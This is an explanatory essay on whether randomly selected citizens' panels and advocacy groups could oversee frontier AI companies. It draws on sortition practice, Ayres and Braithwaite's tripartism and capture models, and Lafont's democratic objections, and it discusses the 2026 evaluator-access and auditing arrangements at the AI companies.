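# Randomly Selected Citizens' Panels and Advocacy Groups as Overseers of AI Companies

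## What are citizens' panels and advocacy groups, and what would they oversee?

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment. An advocacy group is an organisation that promotes a cause or interest through campaigning, monitoring, lobbying or lawsuits. Political theorists and campaigners have proposed both as outside overseers of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies largely decide for themselves how their models behave and how much danger to tolerate, while people who have no say in either decision bear the consequences.

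Sortition is the selection of people for a public task by lottery. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and common-law countries still use a version of it to choose juries. Its modern revival began in the 1980s and sped up after 2010. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, counted 733 such exercises between 1986 and October 2023, according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes the method. Their subjects ranged from town planning to climate change, and the best-known panels, in Ireland, considered same-sex marriage and abortion. Most advised public authorities, and using a panel to oversee a private company is a much newer idea.

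### How a citizens' panel is made

Names vary with size and country. DemocracyNext lists "jury", "panel" and "council" as other names for the same thing, and academics tend to write "deliberative mini-public". A citizens' assembly is the large kind, usually with 40 to 150 members or more, who meet over several days or weekends and write recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which a randomly selected group that resembles the wider population spends a long time learning and discussing, then makes joint recommendations.

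To start recruiting, the organiser picks several thousand addresses at random from a list and sends each one a letter explaining the topic, the dates and the pay. Usually only a few people reply per hundred letters. The main difference from jury service is that nobody has to come.

The people who reply are rarely a fair cross-section of the population, so organisers usually use stratified selection, a lottery among the volunteers that is adjusted so the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. For each group within a trait, the organiser sets a quota, meaning a minimum and maximum number of seats. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-seat panel for the state of Wisconsin, with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters,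 and with 30 to 36 people who have a college degree and 64 to 70 who don't. Software then searches for panels that meet every quota and picks one of them at random.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the adjustment does. Suppose an organiser wants 100 members in a country where 30% of adults have a degree. She writes to 10,000 households, inviting one adult from each, and 400 people volunteer. Graduates are more likely to volunteer, so 240 of the 400 have degrees and 160 do not. A simple random draw from the volunteers would produce a panel of about 60% graduates, twice their share of the population. She therefore reserves 30 seats for graduates and 70 for everyone else, and holds a draw within each group. A graduate volunteer now has a 12.5% chance of a seat (30 in 240), while a volunteer without a degree has a chance of about 44% (70 in 160).

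Roughly 3,000 of the letters went to graduates and 7,000 to other people, and the same share of each group, one in a hundred, ends up on the panel. But quotas correct only for traits the organiser counts. If the volunteers also trust institutions more than their neighbours do, a quota on education will not correct that.

Some of the chosen members then don't turn up. Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and childcare or a work shift can get in the way. Across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. Suppose that in the invented case, 14 of the 70 non-graduates and 3 of the 30 graduates are missing on the first morning. If the organiser fills the 17 empty seats at random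 from the 300 remaining volunteers, 210 of whom are graduates, she will get about 12 more graduates and 5 non-graduates. The panel will then have about 39 graduates instead of the 30 she planned for.

Organisers guard against this by choosing alternates before they know who will be absent. Many use rules of thumb. Assos and colleagues instead use records of past panels to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then look for the alternates that minimise the expected gap between the final panel and its quotas. On data from real assemblies, this method kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual practice did, and with fewer alternates.

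Organisers usually pay members for their time and cover travel to in-person meetings. Without these payments, an assembly would over-represent people who can give up a weekend unpaid.

Once they meet, panels follow similar stages across countries. Members get a written briefing, often vetted by an advisory group of people with opposing views. Expert witnesses and interested parties present their cases and take questions. Members then talk in groups of perhaps six to ten, each with a trained facilitator whose job is to keep any one member from dominating. The groups draft proposals, the full panel revises them, and the members vote. Some assemblies adopt a proposal by simple majority, while others require more, such as 80%. The result is normally a report to whoever commissioned the panel.

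### Deliberative polls and online opinion-mapping

A deliberative poll, a design that the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in the late 1980s, uses most of the same steps but produces no report. Researchers survey a representative sample, give its members briefing materials, put them in moderated small groups, let them question experts, and then ask the same survey questions again. The difference between the two sets of answers provides an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to think about the matter. Because participants don't have to agree or write a joint text, a poll can include hundreds or thousands of people, whereas an assembly of that size could hardly draft anything together. However, the organisers write the questions, so participants cannot put forward an option that the survey lacks.

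Online opinion-mapping differs from the other exercises, though reports on public input to AI often group them together. On Polis, the best-known tool, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Software groups participants by their voting patterns and identifies statements that have support in every group. The process is cheap and fast, and participants set much of the agenda themselves. But they do not reply to one another, so there is no discussion in the ordinary sense, and they are not usually chosen by lottery. Some organisers post an open link, while others pay a survey firm for a sample that matches the population on a few traits, which is better than an open link but still not a random draw.

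Assemblies and deliberative polls both involve discussion and, when properly run, both start from a random draw, although the people invited can refuse. Opinion-mapping alone does not produce a citizens' panel. The distinction matters for the experiments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run, because a company can describe any of these methods as "asking the public".

### Advocacy groups

Somebody has to convene a citizens' panel, which normally dissolves when its work is done, whereas an advocacy group forms itself and can watch the same company for years. Advocacy groups, broadly defined, include industry lobbies as well as consumer associations, but proposals for oversight concern groups that claim to act for the public, such as consumer and civil-liberties organisations, child-safety campaigners, and the newer groups that work on AI risk. Tripartism, the oldest developed scheme of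 this kind, would give such a group a seat alongside the regulator and the firm.

Advocacy groups differ most in how they are funded and run. Some rely on members' dues and small gifts, some on foundation grants, and some on one or two wealthy donors. Most AI advocacy groups are young, and foundations and a few wealthy people fund much of their work. "Membership" can mean a vote or merely a place on a mailing list. Members of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, elect its board. In many other groups the board appoints its own successors, and supporters who dislike the leadership can only stop giving.

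Their methods are more alike. Staff compare what companies publish with what they do. They brief journalists and legislators, file complaints with regulators, organise protests and open letters, help employees who want to report wrongdoing, and go to court where the law lets them. Some groups employ people with technical skill. Advocacy groups still differ from evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The two overlap somewhat, since evaluators also argue in public for stronger rules, but a company lets evaluators in to run tests and would have no such reason to admit campaigners.

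### Four tasks of oversight

"Overseeing an AI company" can mean at least four jobs, which call for quite different skills:

1. Setting values and rules for models. Should a chatbot give its opinion on abortion if a user asks? When should it refuse a request, and whose instructions win when a user and a business customer want different things?
2. Setting how much risk is acceptable. A new model may speed up medical research and also make it slightly easier to build a biological weapon. Someone has to decide how large the second effect may be before the company must hold the model back.
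3. Checking whether a company keeps its safety framework, that is, its published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do when they reach set danger levels. The checker has to find out whether the company ran the tests, whether the tests were any good, and whether the safeguards exist outside the document.
4. Making the company answer for a breach, through public exposure, a fine, a lawsuit, a change of management or an order to withdraw the model.

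The first two are largely questions of value, though answering the second sensibly requires some grasp of the facts. The third is investigative and often highly technical, and the fourth depends on power.

### Who does these jobs in December 2026

Anthropic sets the rules for its Claude models in a constitution, and OpenAI sets the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Each company also sets its own danger levels in its safety framework. Both have consulted the public on the rules for their models, but neither has let the public decide them.

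The third task changed in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported an accompanying commitment to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. They would work inside the company and see much of what its own staff can see, instead of testing a finished model from outside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026, written with Audrey Tang).

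Anthropic acted first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, but outsiders can see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. This is a fair argument for giving outsiders access, but it leaves open which outsiders should have it.

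OpenAI's version came on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than the September pledge suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". According to Apollo, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Many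 safety researchers took the same view in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In addition to these pledges, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from late September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that boards of directors would independently review the auditors' reports.

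The accord at first had no deadlines. Reuters reported the first ones on 4 December, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, both of which weaken the scheme.

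A June 2026 executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to draw up a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). De Mooy calls the framework secretive, so it does little to help people outside government check whether a company is keeping its word.

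The fourth task is the weakest. A company that ignores its evaluators or misses a date in the accord risks embarrassment, but none of these accounts reports that the accord sets out a penalty. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does oblige large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek fines. Amodei wants federal legislation to go further, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for it. Such a law would require companies to accept evaluators they now admit voluntarily.

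The companies and the White House have announced roles for company staff, directors, government officials and technical specialists. Neither the companies' announcements nor the published deadlines include a seat for lay people or advocacy groups. The evaluators come from outside the companies, and METR's reports will be public, but Landemore and Tang point out that the labs engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they judge against.

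## What powers does an outside overseer need, and can a panel hold them?

The evaluators and officials who watch AI companies in late 2026 deal repeatedly with the same few firms. Scholars of regulation have long distrusted such arrangements because familiarity makes an overseer more useful but also easier to win over. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) addresses this problem in its third chapter by proposing tripartism, which gives an advocacy group real powers alongside the regulator and the firm.

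### Why repeated dealings breed both cooperation and capture

Braithwaite, a criminologist, had earlier studied 96 Australian business regulators with Peter Grabosky. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. This may be because people who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word, which lets each side be flexible, or because the inspectors have become too lenient. The same conditions encourage both, since a bribe is also worth more to both parties if they can repeat it, and long acquaintance lets them find out at little risk whether the other is open to one.

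Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating their inspectors. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, mentions appointing outsiders with no history in the industry for the same purpose. But when an inspector will be gone next year, both the inspector and the firm have little reason to build a working relationship. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), makes the same criticism of narrowing an agency's discretion or spreading its work over many industries, since each measure protects against capture but makes cooperation harder.

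The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are in much this position, since sitting beside the staff is also how sympathy grows.

### The pollution game

To work out what a third party would change, Ayres and Braithwaite use a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised for pollution control. A firm whose factory emits sulphur can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The agency can enforce the rules flexibly, overlooking technical violations, or strictly, insisting on the letter of the law. Each cell of the payoff table shows the sulphur removed in a year and what the firm pays.

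| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2m | 125 tons, $4m |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1m | 75 tons, $3m |

A willing firm under a flexible agency does well because it can spend its money on whatever cleans the air most cheaply. But each side gains by cheating. Evasion saves the firm $1m whether the agency is flexible or strict, and strictness removes 25 more tons of pollution whatever the firm does. An agency cheats, for example, when it lets a firm install a new cleaning process and then also demands the scrubber named in the regulations. If both sides follow their own interest, they remove 75 tons for $3m, which is worse for each of them than the 100 tons for $2m they would get by cooperating.

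This is a prisoner's dilemma, and repeated interaction can solve it. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, so it starts out flexible, turns strict the year after the firm evades, and relents once the firm complies. A firm that always evades now saves $1m in the first year and loses $1m every year after that.

Whether the prospect deters the firm depends on δ, the value the firm places on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose work on cooperation Scholz built on, showed that δ must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) for cooperation to last. T is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both cheat, and S the payoff for cooperating with a cheat. For the firm these are −1, −2, −3 and −4, in millions of dollars, so both fractions equal one half. The agency's tonnages also give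 one half. Cooperation therefore lasts if each side values next year's result at more than half of this year's. If the firm expects no next round, δ is zero and cooperation collapses.

Tit for tat also needs an agency that wants to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite describe capture as a change in what the agency cares about. The agency gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to the public's, where α runs from 0 (fully independent) to 1 (the agency wants whatever the firm wants).

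Suppose removing 25 tons of pollution is worth $1m to the public. The firm has evaded, and the agency must decide whether to enforce strictly, which would remove 25 more tons and cost the firm another $2m. With α at 0.2, the agency counts a public gain of $0.8m against a loss to the firm of $0.4m, so it enforces. With α at 0.4, it counts $0.6m against $0.8m and does not enforce. Once α exceeds one third, the firm can evade every year at a cost of $1m, and the public gets 50 tons removed instead of 100.

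However, some sympathy for the firm is useful. If the firm has complied and the agency is considering demanding the scrubber too, the agency would also be weighing 25 tons against $2m, and a little sympathy would keep it from making the demand. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to preserve it. They want to stop regulators from failing to punish evasion, which they think is the more common fault.

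### The three powers

Tripartism gives an advocacy group three things:

1. Access, for the group and all its members, to the information the regulator has.
2. A seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. The same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

None of these powers is much use alone. A group without the information cannot tell a firm that complies from one that evades. Without a seat in the negotiations, it learns of a deal after the firm has spent money on it, and can only try to overturn it. If the group cannot go to court, the firm and the regulator have little reason to listen to it. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to sue rarely, since a lawsuit costs more than a negotiation and settles less, but they think the right to sue is why a group's views count in negotiations.

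Workplace safety is their clearest example, and by 1992 most Australian states had reformed their law roughly along these lines. Workers elect a safety representative, who accompanies the government inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the inspector's report. If the inspector declines to prosecute or to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the case. In the United States, the False Claims Act similarly lets private parties sue contractors who defraud the government.

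Legal rights alone are not enough. Ayres and Braithwaite say tripartism will fail where the weaker party has no power base or information base, and they want the state to pay for technical consultants and lawyers.

Judged by this list, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have a good deal of information, but neither company has announced that they have a right to sue it. Tripartism also requires a law and an agency to enforce it, and a voluntary pledge provides neither. The closest example in the United States is California's SB 53, which the state's attorney general enforces. A tripartite version would give an advocacy group the same information as the attorney general and let it bring the case if the attorney general declined to.

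Ayres and Braithwaite designed the scheme for carrying out rules that a legislature has already settled, and they thought a single group was too narrow a basis for writing new ones. The scheme is therefore useful for checking whether a company follows its safety framework and deciding what happens if it doesn't. It is much less useful for deciding how a chatbot should behave or how much risk the public should accept.

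### What each extra enforcer adds to the price of capture

Standing to sue gives the most protection against capture. If the agency and several groups can each enforce alone, a firm that wants to evade the rules has to win over all of them, because any one that holds out can still take it to court. In the game's notation, the effective level of capture is the lowest α among the overseers.

Suppose it costs a firm $2m to capture one overseer, and evasion is worth $7m to it. If an agency is the only overseer, the firm can capture it and come out $5m ahead. Each group with equal standing to enforce the rules adds $2m to the firm's costs without increasing what it gains from evasion. With two groups alongside the agency, the firm spends $6m and still makes $1m. With three, it would have to spend $8m to gain $7m, so it does better to comply.

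Ayres and Braithwaite think this understates the protection. Some campaigners cannot be bought (they name Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate), and money spent buying off the other groups is wasted if one such person refuses. The more groups there are, the more likely one of them has such a person.

The sum can also overstate the protection, because it counts a separate payment for each overseer. If three groups depend on the same foundation, which is a real possibility in AI advocacy, one payment may be enough to influence all of them. A firm also doesn't always have to pay. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that regulators often go easy on firms because conflict makes their working lives miserable, or because they have come to believe that the country's interest and the company's are the same. If that belief is widespread, it can lead an agency and three advocacy groups to go easy on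 a firm without any payment.

### Contestable guardianship

A watchdog needs someone to watch it, and adding a second watchdog raises the same problem. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer, contestable guardianship, draws on the economic theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist keeps prices down if a rival could easily enter and take its customers. Likewise, an oversight group that sells out should expect someone to expose it and take its place.

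Groups compete for the third seat, and people within each group compete to represent it. If every existing group became lenient, citizens could found another, so a firm could never be sure that it had finished paying. The threat that a group will step in can be enough, even if it never does. Braithwaite once headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the committees that write product standards. For many others, it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes, so that the committee knew it might still join.

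Somebody must still decide which group gets the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite mention two proposals: parties could name their preferred groups in election manifestos, or every citizen could receive a voucher to assign to a group. They also want the state to deny the role to groups that are not run democratically, which would exclude many groups whose boards choose their own successors.

One weakness of the analogy, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that few real markets are contestable, and studies of American airline routes, once a favourite example, did not support the theory. AI makes the analogy harder to apply, because rivals can expose a bad deal only if they can see it. Tripartism opens the regulator's files to every member of the group for this reason, but no company or government will circulate the results of a biological-weapons test that widely. If only a few cleared representatives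 can read the evidence, the other members must take their word for it, and a rival who suspects a sell-out has no evidence to support the claim.

### The zealous group

A group that no company can buy may still do harm. Ayres and Braithwaite worry most about the "zealous" group, which prefers confrontation to results and attacks firms that are already cooperating. Activists may enjoy seeing themselves as crusaders. A union leader can win more votes by losing a glorious fight than by settling quietly, and an environmental group that becomes conciliatory may lose donors.

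Such groups are more dangerous when each has the right to enforce alone, because they can use that right to block good deals as well as corrupt ones. If each of three groups independently has a 10% chance of suing over a sound agreement, the agreement has a 27% chance of going to court.

Scholz found some evidence for the worry. Across 34 American states, enforcement of workplace safety rules prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that the finding counts against tripartism, because Scholz measured involvement by how many complaints workers filed, and workers may complain more when enforcement is bad. In any case, the right to file a complaint is much weaker than the right to take part in negotiations.

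Their main reply is that exclusion causes the zeal. A group that regulators normally shut out takes all it can when it gets a chance to act, because it does not know when the next will come. It also can't play tit for tat, since it cannot see what the firm did. In the pollution game, forcing strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether or not the firm complied, so an uninformed group always does better by forcing it. A group with information and a lasting seat can go easy on a firm that complies and expect something in return next year. Its leaders can also show members real gains, where before they could offer only symbolic victories. The Australian and Swedish trade union federations, which were powerful and long used to bargaining, generally behaved this way.

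The reply is persuasive for trade unions, whose members lose their jobs if the firm fails. It is less persuasive for a group whose supporters want a company to stop building advanced AI, because such a group does not need the firm to prosper and might use better information only to strengthen its lawsuits. A court would still be a check, since the group would have to convince a judge despite opposing evidence from both the agency and the firm.

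Weak overseers may be a more common problem than overzealous ones. Joseph Rees studied joint safety committees of workers and managers at American worksites. The committees usually agreed within minutes, but when they did not, one superintendent announced his decision without giving reasons, and the workers deferred. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude from this and similar studies that apathy and disorganisation threaten tripartism more than zeal does.

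### The 1993 critique and the evidence since

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 critique, calls the book's arguments suggestive but says they underrate the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". On this view, giving advocacy groups regulatory powers is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

The objection has force because a group with the right to sue can drop a case in return for a donation, or press one that suits a member's business. Ayres and Braithwaite can't easily reply that public interest groups wouldn't do this, since they decline to draw a firm line between public and private interests. They would let flour millers act as the third party in wheat regulation because millers know when wheat prices are too high. Their defence has to be contestability, which works only if there are rivals with the money and information to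 step in.

There is little practical experience to show whether tripartism works, so it is best regarded as a careful argument that nobody has tested well. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case "purely theoretical" and asked others to test it. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a review of the research, began with 1,012 articles and found 65 that assessed how the book's ideas perform, only 30 of them through direct observation. Those 65 cover all of the book's strategies, not just tripartism. The best known is the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates to penalties. Neither of the two applications that the review describes at length, Australia's tax compliance model and an American policy on environmental self-audits, involves a third party that can sue. Scott observes that scholars and officials took up the book's ideas about the state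 much sooner than its ideas about community groups.

### How a citizens' panel measures up

Ayres and Braithwaite had standing organisations in mind, and their chapter does not discuss bodies chosen by lottery. The test below extends their reasoning to those bodies, using invented figures.

A panel's main advantage is that a company cannot easily cultivate its members. A lottery with short terms is an extreme form of inspector rotation. The company doesn't know who the members will be until the draw, and they go home before anyone has had time to sound them out. They have no career in the industry to protect and no long relationship to keep friendly, which removes both paid and unpaid capture.

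The political theorist Samuel Bagg supports using lotteries in government, but in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) he warns that getting more people to participate directly does not in itself keep elites from capturing decisions. He objects to asking randomly chosen citizens to write laws, because such an open-ended task gives elites too much room to steer them, and he thinks oversight suits them better. According to the University of Oxford's *Citizen juries for government decisions could curb corruption, new research suggests*, his proposed Citizen Oversight Jury would check the decisions of elected leaders, and random selection would block some of the informal channels through which the wealthy influence policy. By the same logic, a panel that decides whether a company broke a published rule is harder to steer than one that decides what AI companies ought to do, although a panel's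 sponsor can still shape what it hears.

Access to information is the power a panel could most easily receive. American grand juries show that lay people can hear evidence in secret. But if a panel had 100 members and all of them were replaced every six months, a thousand people would see confidential material in five years. A company would reasonably resist that, and might instead offer summaries that it wrote itself.

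A seat at the negotiating table is harder for a panel to fill. A hundred people cannot negotiate, so the panel would have to send a few delegates, whom the company could then get to know. In the pollution game, the firm behaves this year because someone will remember next year. If the panel dissolves after each round, a firm that evades could next face a hundred newcomers who know nothing about it, and tit for tat would break down. Tit for tat therefore depends on each panel acting on the last one's findings, even if the two share no members.

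A panel would have difficulty using a right to sue, partly for legal reasons. It usually has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, hire a lawyer or appear in court under its own name. A case against a large company can also outlast several panels.

A deeper problem is that majority voting makes a hundred panel members a single enforcer, whereas three advocacy groups with separate standing are three. Suppose 60 of the 100 members think a company broke its safety framework and want to act. If any member could enforce alone, the company would have to change all 60 minds. Under majority rule it has to change only 10, which leaves a tie and no action. It doesn't need to bribe anyone, since one reassuring presentation reaches all 60 at once. In the earlier example, where evasion is worth $7m, adding such a panel to the agency raises the number of overseers from one to two. Evasion is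 still profitable unless swaying the panel costs at least $5m.

### Repairing the weak points

Staggered terms would help a panel remember how the company has behaved. If 90 members each served eighteen months, with 30 replaced every six months, 60 members would remain after each change who had already dealt with the company and could tell the newcomers whether it kept its promises. The risk is that the company would have eighteen months to learn who the influential members are. Shorter terms would reduce that risk, but fewer members would remember the company's past conduct.

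The rules could restore some of the lone enforcer's power by letting a minority of the panel trigger a review. If 20 members of a 100-member panel could demand one, the company in the example above would have to persuade 41 of its 60 critics to back down, instead of 10. But almost any random sample of 100 people will include 20 who distrust AI companies, so giving the minority an unconditional right to sue would bring back the problem of the zealous group. A safer rule would let the minority compel an investigation and a public answer from the company, but leave penalties to a majority of the panel, a regulator or a court. Requiring the minority to name the rule it thinks the company broke would also discourage members from demanding reviews only because they dislike the company.

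Even with both changes, the panel would need a permanent secretariat to employ lawyers and keep records. The law could set this up as a corporation or public body governed by the panel. The secretariat could also employ technical staff, negotiate between meetings and continue a lawsuit after the members who voted to sue have left the panel.

It would also bring back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. The director and a few staff would deal with the same company for years, know far more than the members, and decide what the members read. A company that wanted to buy influence would spend its money on the director and staff. The members would therefore need the power to dismiss the director. To know when to use that power, they would also need a source of information that does not pass through the director's office.

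## Who can better claim to speak for the public?

An overseer that takes an AI company to court acts on the public's behalf, and the company will ask what entitles it to do so. There are four common answers. The overseer may resemble the public, with members who have the same mix of backgrounds and opinions. The public may have authorised it, either by voting for it or by electing the people who set it up. It may be accountable to the public, so that outsiders can find out what it did and remove or punish it. Or it may reason well on the public's behalf, which gives people grounds to trust its conclusions whoever its members are.

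Hardly any institution can claim to speak for the public on every ground. Voters give a parliament its authority and can vote its members out, but those members are mostly richer and better educated than the voters. Citizens' panels base their claim on how closely their members resemble the public and how they reason about the issues. Advocacy groups barely resemble the public, but they can claim to know what a particular set of people want, because those people joined to pursue it.

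### What people would think if they had the time

Fishkin argues that ordinary polls record people's reactions to headlines. One vote among millions changes almost nothing, so most people have little reason to study pensions or AI safety. A deliberative poll estimates what they would think with more time and information. The philosopher Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, quotes Fishkin's claim that such a poll "has a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people".

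Fishkin's favourite evidence is a large change in participants' opinions. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering replacing the state pension, which current workers pay for, with individual investment funds. In a deliberative poll, 69% of participants favoured the funds beforehand and 29% afterwards. Fishkin thinks support fell because participants realised they would carry the investment risk themselves. He asks which majority a government should follow, and compares the choice to a jury trial, where nobody would convict a defendant on the votes jurors might have cast before hearing the evidence.

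Landemore adds that lotteries are more equal than elections, because they give everyone the same chance of serving, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. Landemore (2017), in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, warns that a theory which ties public deliberation to elected parliaments may lose its appeal as parliaments lose theirs. Her later book, *Open Democracy*, gives a central place to assemblies chosen by lottery. The title of a symposium on the book, *Representing and Being Represented in Turn* (Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), describes her idea. She also argues that a random group brings more kinds of experience to a problem than a group of similar experts does, and so may solve it better, though this depends on how much of the problem lay people can judge.

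Every citizen has an equal chance of serving, but that chance can be tiny. If a country of 200 million adults convened a new panel of 150 every six months to oversee its AI companies, a citizen would have about one chance in 11,000 of serving over sixty years of adult life. The idea that citizens serve "in turn" fits a small town with many panels better than a large country with one. Because nearly everyone in the large country would never serve, the case for the panel has to rest on how well its members represent them.

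### How closely a panel resembles the public

In a purely random draw, the chance that a group gets no seat is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the group's share of the population and *n* is the number of seats.

| Group's share of the population | No seat on a panel of 40 | No seat on a panel of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 45% | 5% |
| 1% | 67% | 22% |

A group that makes up 2% of the population would get three seats on the larger panel on average, but it has about a one in five chance of getting one or none. One member cannot show the range of opinion within her group, and she may feel she has to speak for all of it. The problem grows with the size of the population. Landemore wants an assembly for AI that reflects the whole of humanity, but on a random panel of 150 people from around the world, a country the size of Switzerland would have roughly an 86% chance of getting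 no seat.

Chance can also reverse a majority. If 55% of the public favours a rule, a random panel of 40 has almost a one in three chance of starting its discussion without a majority for it. With 150 members, the chance falls to about one in eight. This matters less if discussion changes many minds, as it did in Japan, but a company that lost a close vote could fairly say that a different panel might have voted the other way.

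Quotas guarantee seats for the groups an organiser thinks of, although a panel of 40 has room for only a few quotas. They do much less to correct the bias that arises when people refuse to take part. Only 3% of the people invited to Belgium's G1000 agreed to take part, and 30% of those selected did not attend. The acceptance rate was 7% for the British Columbia assembly on electoral reform and 8% for the Dutch Civic Forum, where barely half of the selected members attended. Researchers have often found too many graduates, older people and men on panels.

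Bias in attitude is harder to correct. Suppose that half of a country's non-graduates and a fifth of its graduates distrust institutions, and that graduates make up 30% of adults. Distrustful people are then 41% of the population. If 1% of them accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else, a panel of 100 drawn at random from the volunteers will have about 19 distrustful members instead of 41. Giving non-graduates 70 of the seats raises the figure only to about 20, because the non-graduates who volunteer are unusually trusting. Under-representing distrustful people is an especially awkward fault in a body meant to check powerful companies. The organiser could also ask volunteers about their attitudes and set a quota for those, but would have to know the right share in advance and hope that people answered honestly.

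Panels still resemble the public far more closely than any available alternative. Lafont opposes giving them power but grants that they represent the population better than judges, experts or political elites do. An advocacy group's staff and donors are self-selected, and nobody checks whether their ages, schooling or opinions match the public's.

### Lafont's objection

Lafont objects that giving a panel the power to decide means asking everyone else to obey people they never chose. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), she defines "blind deference" as deferring without any reason to expect that the decision will match the one you would have made yourself, had you thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about tax policy and picks the candidate whose values she shares does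 not.

On this definition, neither ignorance of the subject nor delegating the decision makes deference blind. But deference can be blind even when citizens consent to it. Jane Mansbridge, another theorist of democracy, suggested that deference is not blind if citizens authorise a body and can take the authority back. Lafont replies that citizens could authorise a dictator on the same terms, and nobody would call the result self-government.

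She had earlier posed a dilemma for the panels' defenders. If people should obey a panel because it reaches good conclusions, it is unclear why the panel should mirror the population. An organiser might get better conclusions by adding foreign specialists, or by excluding people with a stake in the outcome, as lawyers do when they pick a jury. The same logic would let panels replace elections, since voters get no briefing. If people should instead obey the panel because its members are like them, deliberation weakens that reason by changing the members. After several weekends of evidence, they may hold opinions that most of the public does not. Even a panel that perfectly mirrors a divided country contains people on both sides, so a citizen who reads that it voted 60 to 40 does not know which side resembles her.

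This last step seems too strong. Suppose 65 of 100 members of a fair panel support a limit on what chatbots may say to children. A citizen who has no view on the limit, and no idea how she differs from the average person, can estimate a chance of about 65% that she would have supported it too. Similarly, in the Japanese poll, at least 40 of every 69 people who had favoured the investment funds stopped favouring them, so someone who wasn't polled and still favours them has reason to suspect that she would have changed her mind too. Such evidence about any one person is weak, but it is better than chance.

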